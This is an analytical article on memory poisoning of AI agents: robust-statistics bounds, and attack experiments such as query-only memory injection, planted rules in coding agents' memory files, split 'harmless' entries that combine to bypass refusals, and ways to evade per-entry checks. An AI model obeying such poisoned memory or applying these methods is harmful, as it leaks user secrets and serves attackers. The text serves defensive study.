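# How far untrusted inputs can move an AI agent's stored state: which bounds hold and which only slow an attacker

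## Stored state, untrusted input and the tools for measuring influence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing code or answering a customer, and carries them out over many steps. The model usually stays fixed between conversations, so developers give the agent a memory to record what happened for next time. Persistent state is whatever an agent keeps between sessions and uses later. It includes memory entries, notes, reputation scores, user profiles, learned rules and, in systems that keep training, the model's parameters.

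Much of an agent's stored state comes from untrusted input, which is anything from people or pages its operator does not vouch for, such as reviews, e-mails, forum posts and the text of web pages. Researchers have changed agents' memories through ordinary input of this kind, an attack called memory poisoning. A little pressure every day may be enough, without any single day looking odd. So anyone judging a defence wants to know how far hostile input can move the state in total, under what assumptions, and whether the answer changes if the attacker keeps going. Statisticians developed most of the tools for answering these questions decades before AI agents existed.

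### How input becomes state

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes an agent's memory as an update rule. Stripped down, it is

new state = U(old state, input)

where U stands for everything the agent does when it writes to memory. In Du's full version U also takes in the agent's last action, the feedback from its environment and any reward signal. U is rarely a plain append: it may summarise, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, split it into formation, which picks out of the raw material what might be worth keeping, and evolution, which fits the pick into what is already there. A retrieval step later selects the part of the state that the model gets to see.

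An agent's stored state can be a number, such as a trust score, or a vector, a list of numbers that places a text near other texts of similar meaning. Very often it is plain text, and *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) lists conversation records, user profiles, tool outputs and reflection traces (an agent's written comments on its own earlier attempts) among the common kinds. It can also be a rule or stored code that the agent runs again when a similar task turns up.

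How to measure a change in stored state depends on the state's form. A score that goes from 4.0 to 4.3 has moved by 0.3, and vectors have distances too. Text has no natural measure of distance. For example, "refund within 7 days" and "refund within 70 days" differ by one character but set very different deadlines. For text and rules, it often makes more sense to count hostile entries than to measure a distance.

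Displacement is how far the state has moved from where honest input alone would have left it. It is measured from there rather than from the starting point because state also drifts under honest input. Du describes an agent that repeatedly condenses its history until an early instruction, never to call the production database directly, drops out of the summary. This happens without an attacker, and a defence that froze the state would not fix it.

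U can also amplify its input. In another of Du's examples, an agent notes that a user corrected the date format on three separate days and condenses this into a standing preference that applies to every later date. Three hostile messages could presumably create a lasting rule in the same way.

### What an attacker may control

The attacker writes the hostile inputs, and the cautious assumption is that they can contain anything. Work on distributed training usually assumes a stronger attacker. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) assumes that hostile contributors can collude and can see what the honest ones have sent before choosing their own messages.

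The number of hostile inputs matters mostly as a fraction of all inputs. Nearly every result below depends on this fraction, ε, and an attacker can raise it in more than one way, for example by choosing when to send messages. If an agent keeps only its last 100 messages, an attacker who sent 1% of a year's traffic can still fill the whole window with 100 messages in a quiet hour, and ε is 1 for as long as they stay there. The attacker can also wait, as in one attack that Bolatov and colleagues tested, where hostile contributors behave honestly for 50 rounds before attacking.

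An attacker can also gain influence by faking authorship. Many defences limit what each account can do or require several sources to agree, and both kinds fail against a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that this remains possible in a large peer-to-peer network unless a central authority vouches for identities, except under assumptions too strong to expect in practice. A claim that "ε is at most 10%" therefore depends partly on how hard it is to open accounts.

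Before any calculation, we also need to establish whether an attacker can only add hostile data or can also replace honest data. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) treats these separately, and replacement is the stronger attack. Posting a review adds data. But if U deletes old entries to make room, or resolves a contradiction between entries in favour of the new one, an attacker who can only post ends up replacing data as well.

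### The influence function

Suppose an agent keeps one number, say an estimate of how many days a supplier takes to deliver, and computes it from many customers' reports. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate changes when a tiny share of the data sits at a point of the attacker's choosing. Let F be the distribution of honest reports, T the rule that turns a distribution into an estimate, and Δₓ a distribution with all its weight at the point x. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the definition as

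IF(x; T, F) = lim (t→0) [T((1−t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

with t as the hostile share, shrinking to nothing.

If a share t of the reports sits at x and the honest reports have mean μ, the overall mean is (1−t)μ + tx. The mean has therefore shifted by t(x − μ), and dividing by t gives an influence of x − μ, which is unbounded because x can take any value. For example, if 1% of reports sit 1,000 standard deviations from the honest mean, the overall mean moves by ten standard deviations.

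The median needs a little more work. Let m be the honest median and f(m) the density of honest reports at that point, meaning how thickly they crowd around the middle. Put the hostile share t far above m. The new median m′ must have half of all reports below it, and only honest reports lie there, so (1−t)F(m′) = 1/2. That makes F(m′) equal to 1/(2(1−t)), which for small t is about 1/2 + t/2. Close to m the function F climbs at rate f(m), so F(m′) is also about 1/2 + f(m)(m′ − m). Set the two expressions equal, and (m′ − m)/t comes out as

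1 / (2f(m))

A hostile share below m gives the same result with a minus sign. Only the side of m on which x falls matters, so a report of a million days moves the median as far as a report slightly above it.

For normally distributed reports, 1/(2f(m)) is about 1.25 standard deviations, so an attacker who controls 1% of the reports can move the median by roughly 0.0125 standard deviations. Loh gives a theorem that, for well-behaved symmetric distributions, no estimator in a broad class has a smaller worst-case influence than the median.

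The influence of a single input on the median has f(m), the density at the median, in its denominator, so it becomes very large when opinion splits into two camps with hardly anyone in the middle. On such data the median is more fragile than the mean, even though it is usually considered the robust estimator. For example, if eleven honest star ratings consist of six 1s and five 5s, the median is 1. Changing one 1 to a 5 moves the median to 5 but moves the mean only from 2.8 to 3.2.

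### The breakdown point

Influence describes the effect of a vanishingly small share of hostile data, while the breakdown point is the smallest share that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and Groups* uses this convention and credits it to Donoho and Huber in 1983. Other authors, including Loh, use the largest share an estimator survives, so the same estimator on the same ten numbers can have a breakdown point of 5/10 under the first convention and 4/10 under the second.

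For example, the ten numbers 4.1, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 4.9, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 5.9 have a mean and median of 5.0. Suppose an attacker replaces each of the lowest ones with 1,000.

| Replaced by 1,000 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Lowest one | 104.6 | 5.15 |
| Lowest four | 403.2 | 5.75 |
| Lowest five | 502.7 | 502.95 |

One bad value pulls the mean far from the honest values, and a larger bad value would pull it further. The median stays within the range of the honest values with up to four bad values. With five, the two middle values are one honest and one hostile, and their average is slightly above the mean.

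If q of M values are hostile and q is less than half of M, the median stays within the range of the honest values, whatever the hostile values are. This is because at least one honest value lies at or below the median and at least one at or above it. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, checked this on robot arms, where the controller re-plans constantly and combines several overlapping predictions for each movement. In 53,704 time steps with fewer than half the predictions corrupted, the median never left the range of the clean ones, while the mean left it in 81–93% of steps. When exactly half were corrupted, the median left the range in 71–84% of steps, so the protection broke down in practice at the limit the theory gives.

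An attacker who controls half the values can move the estimate arbitrarily far with any estimator that shifts along with its data. The attacker can add a copy of the honest values, shifted by any distance, and no one can tell from the values alone which set is the original.

The breakdown point is a crude measure, and for many agents it is the wrong one. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) points out that a statistic confined to a bounded range never breaks down in this sense, because it cannot be driven to infinity. A star rating between 1 and 5 is one such statistic. An attacker who moves it from 4.6 to 1.2 has not caused a breakdown by this definition, even though the drop harms the seller.

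### Finite does not mean small

What matters more in practice is the worst displacement at a given ε. For the median and normally distributed honest data Loh derives it in one step. The attacker does best by putting every hostile value on the same side, so the displaced median b, in standard deviations, solves (1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the share of a normal distribution lying below b. Hence

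b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1−ε)))

This is an asymptotic bias, the error that remains at a given ε no matter how much data is collected. The table compares it with 1.25ε, the linear approximation from the influence function.

| Attacker's share ε | Straight-line guess | Worst displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 12.5% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 49% | 0.61 | 2.06 |

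Loh quotes a rule of thumb from Hampel and colleagues' textbook that the influence function's straight-line estimate is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are 12.5% and 25%, which roughly matches the table. Beyond 25%, the influence function understates how far an attacker can move the median.

These figures assume that the attacker can only add values. An attacker who can also choose which honest values to remove will delete low ones and insert high ones. The same reasoning then gives Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) instead, which is 0.67 at 25% and 1.28 at 40%.

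*Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) credits Huber with showing in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator that shifts with its data. An attacker can choose the corrupted data so that honest data centred at one value and honest data centred 2b higher produce the same mixture. Any estimate made from the mixture alone must then be off by at least b in one of the two cases.

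An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the data can always shift the estimate somewhat, and the shift can be larger when the honest data isn't normally distributed. According to *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025), the unavoidable bias grows in proportion to ε for normal data, but in proportion to √ε when the variance is only known to be finite. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the bias is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

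### Clipping, trimming and the geometric median

Clipping shrinks any input whose size exceeds a threshold to that threshold. Clipping the ten numbers above to the range from 3 to 7 turns the single hostile 1,000 into a 7, so the mean is 5.29 instead of 104.6. Clipping a vector usually shortens it without changing its direction. With a threshold of 5, for example, (30, 40), whose length is 50, becomes (3, 4). The attacker must not be able to influence the range. If its centre moves with the inputs, small pushes may add up over time.

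The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Trimming 10% from each end of the ten numbers removes the highest and the lowest. The result is 5.19 with one hostile value but 129.6 with two, because one of them survives the trimming. So the operator has to guess ε beforehand. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) name this as the method's drawback in *ROPOLL*, since trimming too little lets hostile values through and trimming too much discards honest data.

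Their own choice is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. It extends the median to vectors and needs no guess at ε, and only at a half does it break down. The guarantee they use takes the following form. If a share 1−ε of the points lies within distance r of the truth, the geometric median lies within

r(1−ε) / √(1−2ε)

wherever the other points are. At ε = 25% that is 1.06r and at 40% it is 1.34r.

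This result is weaker than it looks for long vectors, because r grows with the number of coordinates. In a vector with d coordinates, honest noise accumulates across all of them, so honest points typically lie about √d times as far from the truth as they would along a single coordinate. For a text vector of 1,000 coordinates, that is a factor of about 32. Acharya and colleagues found the same √d growth in simulation. It hardly matters in their application, where a panel of language models grades answers on four or five qualities, but an agent's stored text vectors are far longer.

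Taking an ordinary median in each coordinate ignores how the coordinates combine, so it can miss a faulty report. In the paper's example, the true grades are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a faulty judge reports 0 and 5. Each reported grade is possible on its own, but the pair is strange.

### Small groups and shared errors

With few voters, the breakdown point changes in large steps. Three voters can tolerate only one corrupt member. Adding a fourth doesn't raise that limit, but adding a fifth raises it to two.

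Even if the corrupt share ε averages below one half across a population, a small panel drawn from it can have a corrupt majority. If each of three voters is corrupt 30% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are corrupt in about 22% of votes, and in those votes the median may be worthless. If each is corrupt 10% of the time, this still happens in nearly 3% of votes.

Assuming that the voters fail independently is generous. Voting helps against an attacker who reaches only some of them, but if all three read the same hostile web page, they may all go wrong in the same direction. Jiang proves a version of this for the robot controllers. A corruption that shifts every prediction by the same amount creates no disagreement between them, and no method that compares predictions can remove it.

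### Four kinds of bound

A per-step bound limits how far one input, or one round of inputs, can move the state. For example, Bolatov and colleagues' training method rescales every combined update to a set length, so no round can move the model further than that.

Under its stated assumptions, a ceiling limits how far an attacker can move the stored state in total, however long the attack lasts. For example, if an attacker controls 25% of the data (ε = 0.25) and the rest is normally distributed, the median is off by at most 0.43 standard deviations, whether the attack lasts a day or ten years.

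A budgeted bound holds only while the number of hostile items is at most a stated limit t. For example, the median of ten stored ratings stays within the range of the honest ratings as long as no more than four are hostile (t = 4).

A slowdown increases the number of inputs or the time an attack needs, but it doesn't limit how far the attack can eventually move the stored state. If each account may post ten times a day, an attack that needs 10,000 posts succeeds after 1,000 account-days.

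People often mistake a per-step bound for a ceiling on how far the state can move in total. A thousand steps of length 0.01 can cover a distance of 10. Bolatov and colleagues note that disturbances too small to notice in one round can build up over many. A ceiling needs something more, typically honest input that pulls the state back harder the further it has strayed.

A different weakness of budgets is that an attacker can use them up slowly. If the store keeps everything and t stays at four, an attacker who adds one hostile entry a week makes the guarantee fail in the fifth week. A limit set as a share rather than a count holds up better against this, provided honest input keeps arriving at its usual rate.

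A defence that only slows an attacker can also look like a firm bound if it hasn't been tested against strong enough attacks. Jiang retrained a robot's vision system to be less sensitive to altered images, a defence aimed at the size of a disturbance. It recovered 44% of the performance lost to a published attack, but 7.3% when Jiang changed only the attack's step size, making it larger. The median's protection depends on how many predictions are corrupt, and it did not weaken under stronger attacks.

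### From state to behaviour

These bounds limit how much the agent's stored state can change, but the operator cares about what the agent does, and a small change in state can cause a large change in behavior.

A small shift in stored state can change what an agent does, most plainly in retrieval. If two memory entries match a request with similarity 0.81 and 0.80, and the agent reads only the better match, a shift of 0.02 in one of them can change which entry it reads, and the two may give opposite advice. Thresholds have the same problem. If an agent pays invoices from suppliers with a trust score above 0.70, a rise of 0.02 is enough to get a supplier at 0.69 paid. A ceiling on displacement therefore guarantees behaviour only if the honest state is further from every such switching point than the ceiling allows. The operator can check this for a single score, but for a vector that feeds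 into a large language model, the switching points are usually unknown.

The damage an attacker does depends on the direction and persistence of the push as well as its size. Jiang let a simulated attacker move the median only within the range of the clean predictions, where the guarantee holds in full. On one task, the robot succeeded in 83.5% of attempts when the attacker pushed as far as possible at each step, but in only 65% when it pushed the same way at consecutive steps. Consistent pushing did more damage in all four settings, though the difference was statistically significant in only two, and the robot did not fail outright in any of them.

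## Experiments that changed agents' memories through ordinary input

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups changed what AI agents had stored without breaking into any system. Some sent queries as ordinary users. Others put text into web pages, e-mails and documents that an agent would read while working. Their success rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%, and much of the difference comes from how the agent decides what to store and what to retrieve.

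### Ordinary queries to a shared memory

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that keep one memory for all their users. Their attack, MINJA, needs only a normal user account. Each memory record pairs a past query with the agent's reasoning in answering it. When a new query comes in, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar records and uses them as worked examples. The attacker tries to make the agent, for example, answer queries about one patient with another patient's data.

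The attacker cannot write to memory directly, so they have to get the agent to produce the hostile record. The attacker asks a normal question about one patient and appends a false reason for looking under another patient instead. The agent accepts the reason and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the query several times, including less of the false reason each time. Because the agent copies its reasoning from the similar records it has just stored, it keeps making the mistake even after the false reason is gone from the query. Its memory now holds an innocent-looking query with wrong reasoning attached, and the agent is likely to retrieve that record when the next person asks about the first patient.

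Dong and colleagues used ordinary queries to attack the memories of three kinds of agent running GPT-4 or GPT-4o: one that queries hospital databases, one that shops online and one that answers exam questions. Each set-up had nine pairs of victim and target. For most pairs, they shuffled 15 attack queries among 50 queries from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries led the agent to produce the attacker's reasoning, as did 76.8% of later queries about the victim. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for patient records in one hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

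Fifteen attack queries out of 65 make ε 23%, or more if the shortened repeats count separately. A median would stay bounded at that share, but the agent reads only the few records that most resemble the query, and none of the 50 honest queries concerned the victim. So ε can be close to 1 among the records the agent reads while it is small for the whole store. Adding honest queries on other subjects helped only in some cases. When Dong and colleagues raised their number from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on patient records, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% on the shopping agent. They suggest that queries about different patients are short and look alike, so the agent retrieves unrelated records instead of the hostile ones.

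Legitimate records on the same subject make a much larger difference. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a hospital-database agent, using one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, each with two attack queries. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim patient, success fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively. Doubling the attack queries to four made no significant difference.

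This agent measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. The attack queries contained extra text about the second patient, so honest queries about the first patient were a closer match.

The result is encouraging, but the store held only six records, and two attack queries make a much weaker attack than the original 15. The protection also depends on what the honest records are about, so an attacker would do better to choose a subject on which the memory holds little, such as any new patient in a hospital.

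### Hostile text in pages and documents

Many agents do not share memory between users. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, therefore assume an outsider who cannot send the agent messages at all and can only place text where the agent will read it. They distinguish four channels through which such text gets into long-term memory:

- The agent obeys an instruction to remember something.
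- The agent follows a standing order from its developer to save whatever seems useful.
- The agent condenses a long conversation and stores the summary, a step called compaction.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a procedure for next time.

In all but the first channel, the model's own judgement determines what goes into memory.

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases. In one session, the agent reads the hostile text during a routine task, and a second language model checks whether the attacker's instruction reached memory. In a later session, the agent is asked a related question to test whether it acts on the instruction. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. They report the rate of acting only for cases in which the text had reached memory. Multiplying that rate by the rate of reaching memory gives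 the share of all attempts that changed later behaviour.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | Acted on, if stored | Both | HERMES: stored | Acted on, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for the user to say yes | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
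| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Hostile step in a stored procedure | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

Averaged over the attack classes, about 5% of attempts changed OpenClaw's later behaviour and about 43% changed that of HERMES. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from the rest of the design. HERMES saves more readily, compacts after only 2,200 characters and puts its stored memory into the prompt of every new session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. (OpenClaw has no channel for stored procedures, hence the blanks.)

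The repetition attack matters most for a patient attacker, who makes the same claim in several places, word for word or in paraphrase. When the agent compacts its memory, it treats repetition as a sign of importance, so the claim gains weight with each hostile input that repeats it.

*Zombie Agents*, a 2026 attack on web-searching agents, also relies on quantity. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), it works only if the agent stores the same hostile text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would prevent the attack. An attacker might get around that by paraphrasing the text.

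Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to catch hostile instructions. The best caught 84% of attacks containing recognisable signals such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like normal facts or records. One limitation is that for e-mail, Slack and web browsing, the study placed the hostile text in a labelled block next to the user's request, whereas a deployed agent would fetch it with a tool.

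### Content already in the memory files

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, can keep long-term instructions as plain text files in the user's working folder. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) first tried to make the agents overwrite these files by showing them hostile outside content, and found it difficult. They suspect that the agents treat the files as more privileged than other text. These attempts were preliminary and the paper gives no figures for them, so they are weak evidence that hostile content cannot change the files this way.

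They then planted the content themselves, since a user might import it by copying someone else's configuration from a public repository. One planted rule was to add code that prints the user's private key, another was to use an old software package with known security holes, and a third was to recommend a particular credit card. The user then made a routine request. Each figure below comes from ten trials.

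| Model | Prints the private key | Installs the unsafe package | Recommends the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With ten trials, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 97%, so small differences in the table mean little. Each rule was also in a different file, which makes the columns hard to compare. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the unsafe package because it told the user to do the installation, but this is not really a success, since the model still accepted the rule and copied it into a more trusted file.

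Refusing a hostile instruction does not remove it from memory. Gadgil and colleagues also ran sequences of three sessions, with an unrelated task in the middle. Opus 4.7 refused to print the key every time, but the rule was still in the memory file at the end of all ten sequences, and a weaker model might later obey it. With Haiku 4.5, the share of sessions that printed the key rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last. By the last session, the project already contained key-printing code from the first, and the model had become less cautious. Cleaning the memory file would not have removed this code.

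### One insertion followed through later sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a single hostile input keeps affecting an agent. The benchmark has 155 task sequences of up to 60 sessions and runs on five memory systems that differ in what they store, such as extracted facts, linked notes or a graph of relations. Hostile text appears once, at the end of a tool's output, and the agent gets only ordinary tasks after that.

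The benchmark records whether the text reaches memory and whether the agent retrieves it later. It also measures the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the share of sequences in which this happens at least once. In one test, the first share was 5.3% and the second was 45%.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model and all tasks from one domain, the attack affected 15–46% of sequences, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues then had another model revise the hostile text for each system, using feedback from trial runs, and the range rose to 30–71%.

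With the revised text and a memory system called A-MEM, the agent followed the attacker in 19% of the sessions in which it read the text, but in 44% of later tasks. Checking the agent's behavior only when it reads the text would therefore miss much of the attack's effect.

Hostile content also multiplied. When an agent acts on a hostile memory, it may store a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the instruction. In A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that returned hostile content included at least one entry written or rewritten after the original insertion. This weakens budgeted bounds, because one hostile input can use up several of the t entries they allow for.

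The attack was weaker when the memory already held honest conversations, as in Sunil and colleagues' much smaller test. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations before a mixed set of tasks. The attack then had no effect on any later task in one system, Letta, but still affected 13% to 45% of sequences in the other four. Each run contained one hostile insertion, so these results don't show what many small ones would do.

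### Harmless entries that do harm together

An attacker can spread an attack over several memory entries, none of which would look wrong to a reviewer. In an example from *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), someone tells an agent three things on separate occasions: that the company has a second server for releasing software, that this server is faster, and what its address is. Each could be true and worth remembering, but together they can lead the agent to send the company's software to the attacker. On the paper's benchmark of 1,227 cases, checks made when entries were written to memory stopped many plainly hostile entries but did not reliably stop sets like this one.

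Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, automated the idea against self-evolving agents, which write a short lesson after each task and consult their lessons later. Their attacking model, EvoBreak, tries to make the agent help with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. It gives the agent a harmless task, reads the lesson the agent stores, and chooses the next task based on what the harmful request still needs. Once the lessons cover enough, EvoBreak rewords the request to fit them and sends it in a fresh session, where only the stored lessons remain. The attack is supposed to use only tasks and lessons that a judge model considers harmless when it sees each one alone.

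Yan and colleagues tested the EvoBreak attack on two self-evolving frameworks, SE-Agent and ReasoningBank, running on GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 500 harmful requests from two public collections, and the agents already had lessons from mathematics, coding or general reasoning. EvoBreak succeeded in 86% of attempts on average, compared with 62% for the best rival method, which only rewrites the request.

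Some of EvoBreak's success also comes from rewording the request. On one of the collections, with Llama as the target model, the reworded request succeeded in 26–31% of attempts on its own and in 87–91% with the stored lessons in place, so the lessons added roughly 60 percentage points.

The attacker in this experiment can read every lesson its tasks produce, which many real agents would not allow. Hiding the lessons might offer only limited protection, though, because EvoBreak still succeeded in 63–68% of attempts when it followed a fixed plan and did not adjust to what the agent had stored.

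Yan and colleagues also varied how many of the attacker's lessons stayed in memory. The attack's success was limited when only a small part of the set remained, and rose faster and faster as the set neared completion. A monitor that extrapolated from the first few lessons would therefore underestimate the danger. But a defender who deletes only part of the set may undo much of the attack. Honest lessons stored before the attack diluted its effect only gradually.

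### Correct answers that teach a wrong rule

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can work even when the stored material is correct. It targets the step in which an agent reflects on recent cases and writes a general rule. The attacker submits an unusual problem with a solution that works for it but fails on most ordinary problems, and adds a warning that handling the problem any other way will lead to disaster. A fact-checker finds no error in the solution, and the warning is at least plausible. The agent then writes a rule to use the odd method whenever a similar problem comes up.

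Wang and colleagues tried this on school mathematics, medical exam questions and tool use. A simple agent with GPT-4o solved 91% of the mathematics problems with honest memories and 40% after the attack. Its accuracy on the medical questions fell from 87% to 43%. The attack on tool use aimed to waste resources, and it raised the average number of steps per task from 1.2 to 2.9. A stronger model did not protect the agent in mathematics, where OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 99% to 29%. It held up better in medicine, falling from 93% to 69%.

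Correct but unrepresentative cases had little effect by themselves. In mathematics, the attack succeeded in 15% of tests when it used only the problem and its solution, and in 59% when it added the warning. The attack therefore relies on more than correct cases, and a reviewer could question why a maths problem comes with a threat of disaster. The automatic reviewer in the experiment checked for harmful content, factual errors and faulty logic. It reduced this attack's success rate to 40%, but reduced those of the four other attacks in the comparison to below 15%.

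The attack had little effect when the attacker supplied only a small share of the batch of cases the agent reflected on. Success rose steeply as that share grew and was highest when every case in the batch was hostile. An attacker therefore benefits from good timing, as with the message window in the previous section.

Once the rule exists, ordinary use does not seem to remove it quickly. The attack still succeeded in 72% of the tool tests after 50 further honest queries. A limit on how far the state can move usually requires honest input to move it back, and honest input had only a weak effect here.

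### Why single influences do not add up

The effect of a memory entry on an agent's behaviour depends on what else is in memory. So even if a defender measures the effect of each new entry and always finds it below some small δ, t hostile entries could together change the behaviour by more than tδ.

Suppose the server attack needs all three remarks, and the agent scores 0 if it acts properly and 1 if it does what the attacker wants. With any one or two of the remarks added to a clean memory, the agent scores 0, so the remarks' individual effects add up to 0, but with all three it scores 1. Testing larger groups soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 entries contain about 166 million groups of three, and the attacker could split the message into four.

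Gao and colleagues work in the opposite direction and remove entries from the set the agent has retrieved. Let r be the agent's response to the full set, r₋ᵢ its response without entry i, and d a measure of how much two responses differ. The influence of entry i is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

and for two entries they define an interaction

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

where r₋ᵢⱼ is the response without either. If the effects simply add up, Ω is 0. The table works this out for three pairs of hostile entries that do the same total damage.

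| How the two entries work | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Effect of removing both | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does half the damage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Gao and colleagues look for a positive Ω, which indicates entries that work only in combination. A negative Ω is more dangerous for a bound. When either entry is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing because the other still has the same effect, so both look harmless and their influences add up to 0. MINJA's near-identical records and the copies in MemoryDojo may well behave this way.

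Testing memory entries by adding them one at a time misses entries that only have an effect together, and testing by removing them one at a time misses entries that can substitute for each other. An attacker can evade both tests by storing two copies of each of two remarks that are both needed. Adding any one of the four entries to a clean memory, or removing any one from the full set, then leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, even though the four together change it completely.

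An attacker who adds t entries can move the result by at most tδ if δ limits the effect of each entry whatever the memory already contains, including the attacker's earlier entries. Clipping provides such a limit for numbers. If ten values are clipped to the range from 3 to 7, replacing one moves their mean by at most 0.4 whatever the other nine are, so replacing three moves it by at most 1.2. For text that a language model reads, the only safe δ may be 1, because the last remark in a set can raise the score from 0 to 1. A budgeted bound avoids this problem if it limits the combined effect of every possible set of up to t hostile entries, as the median's guarantee does.

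### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to add instructions that favor them to the memories of other people's AI assistants, a practice that Microsoft (2026) called "AI Recommendation Poisoning" in a security report. A website offers a button for an AI summary of the page. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, the assistant has little evidence that someone else wrote it.

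Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in e-mail traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and free software exists for adding such buttons to a site. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figures do not show how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their recommendations. The company says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

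Gadgil and colleagues describe two further cases, both involving outside software. The security firm Snyk documented malicious add-ons for agents, distributed through a public registry, that altered the agents' memory files. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated that a malicious software package could change Claude Code's memory for every project on a machine and survive a restart, and Anthropic has since closed that route. The package changed the files itself, so a limit on what the agent may write to its own memory would probably not have stopped it.

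## A running average that accepts only nearby inputs

An operator can limit the damage from bad input to a stored number or vector by ignoring anything too far from the current value. For example, an agent that stores an average delivery time of five days might discard every report more than two days away from it, so a report of 1,000 days has no effect. But the acceptable range moves with the average. A report of seven days is accepted and raises the average slightly, so the agent will next accept a report slightly above seven.

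Researchers studied this weakness in detectors for viruses and network attacks before AI agents had memories. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis to Nelson's 2005 work and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, extended the analysis to detectors that forget old data and to attackers who control only part of the traffic.

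The detector turns each input into a vector x and stores the average s of the inputs it has accepted as normal. If x is within distance r of s, the detector accepts it and updates s. Otherwise it raises an alarm and leaves s unchanged. The radius r is fixed, because a radius that changed with the data would give the attacker a second value to manipulate.

The attacker wants to move s until the detector accepts a malicious input that lies outside the radius, such as a web request that takes over a server. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the current value of s and can add inputs but not change stored ones. The best hostile input then lies exactly r away from s, in the direction of the malicious one, because the detector would reject anything further out and anything closer would move s less. Displacement D is the distance s has moved in this direction, measured in radii.

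### Three rates of displacement

Suppose the detector keeps all its data and has seen n honest inputs before the attack, and that only hostile inputs arrive from then on. The k-th hostile input is one of n + k inputs in the average and lies one radius away from it, so it moves the average by 1/(n + k) radii. After i hostile inputs,

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Moving the average by D radii therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) hostile inputs. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is 19,086 inputs. Each further radius multiplies the total amount of data required by about 2.7. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so the rule slows an attacker without limiting how far the average can eventually move.

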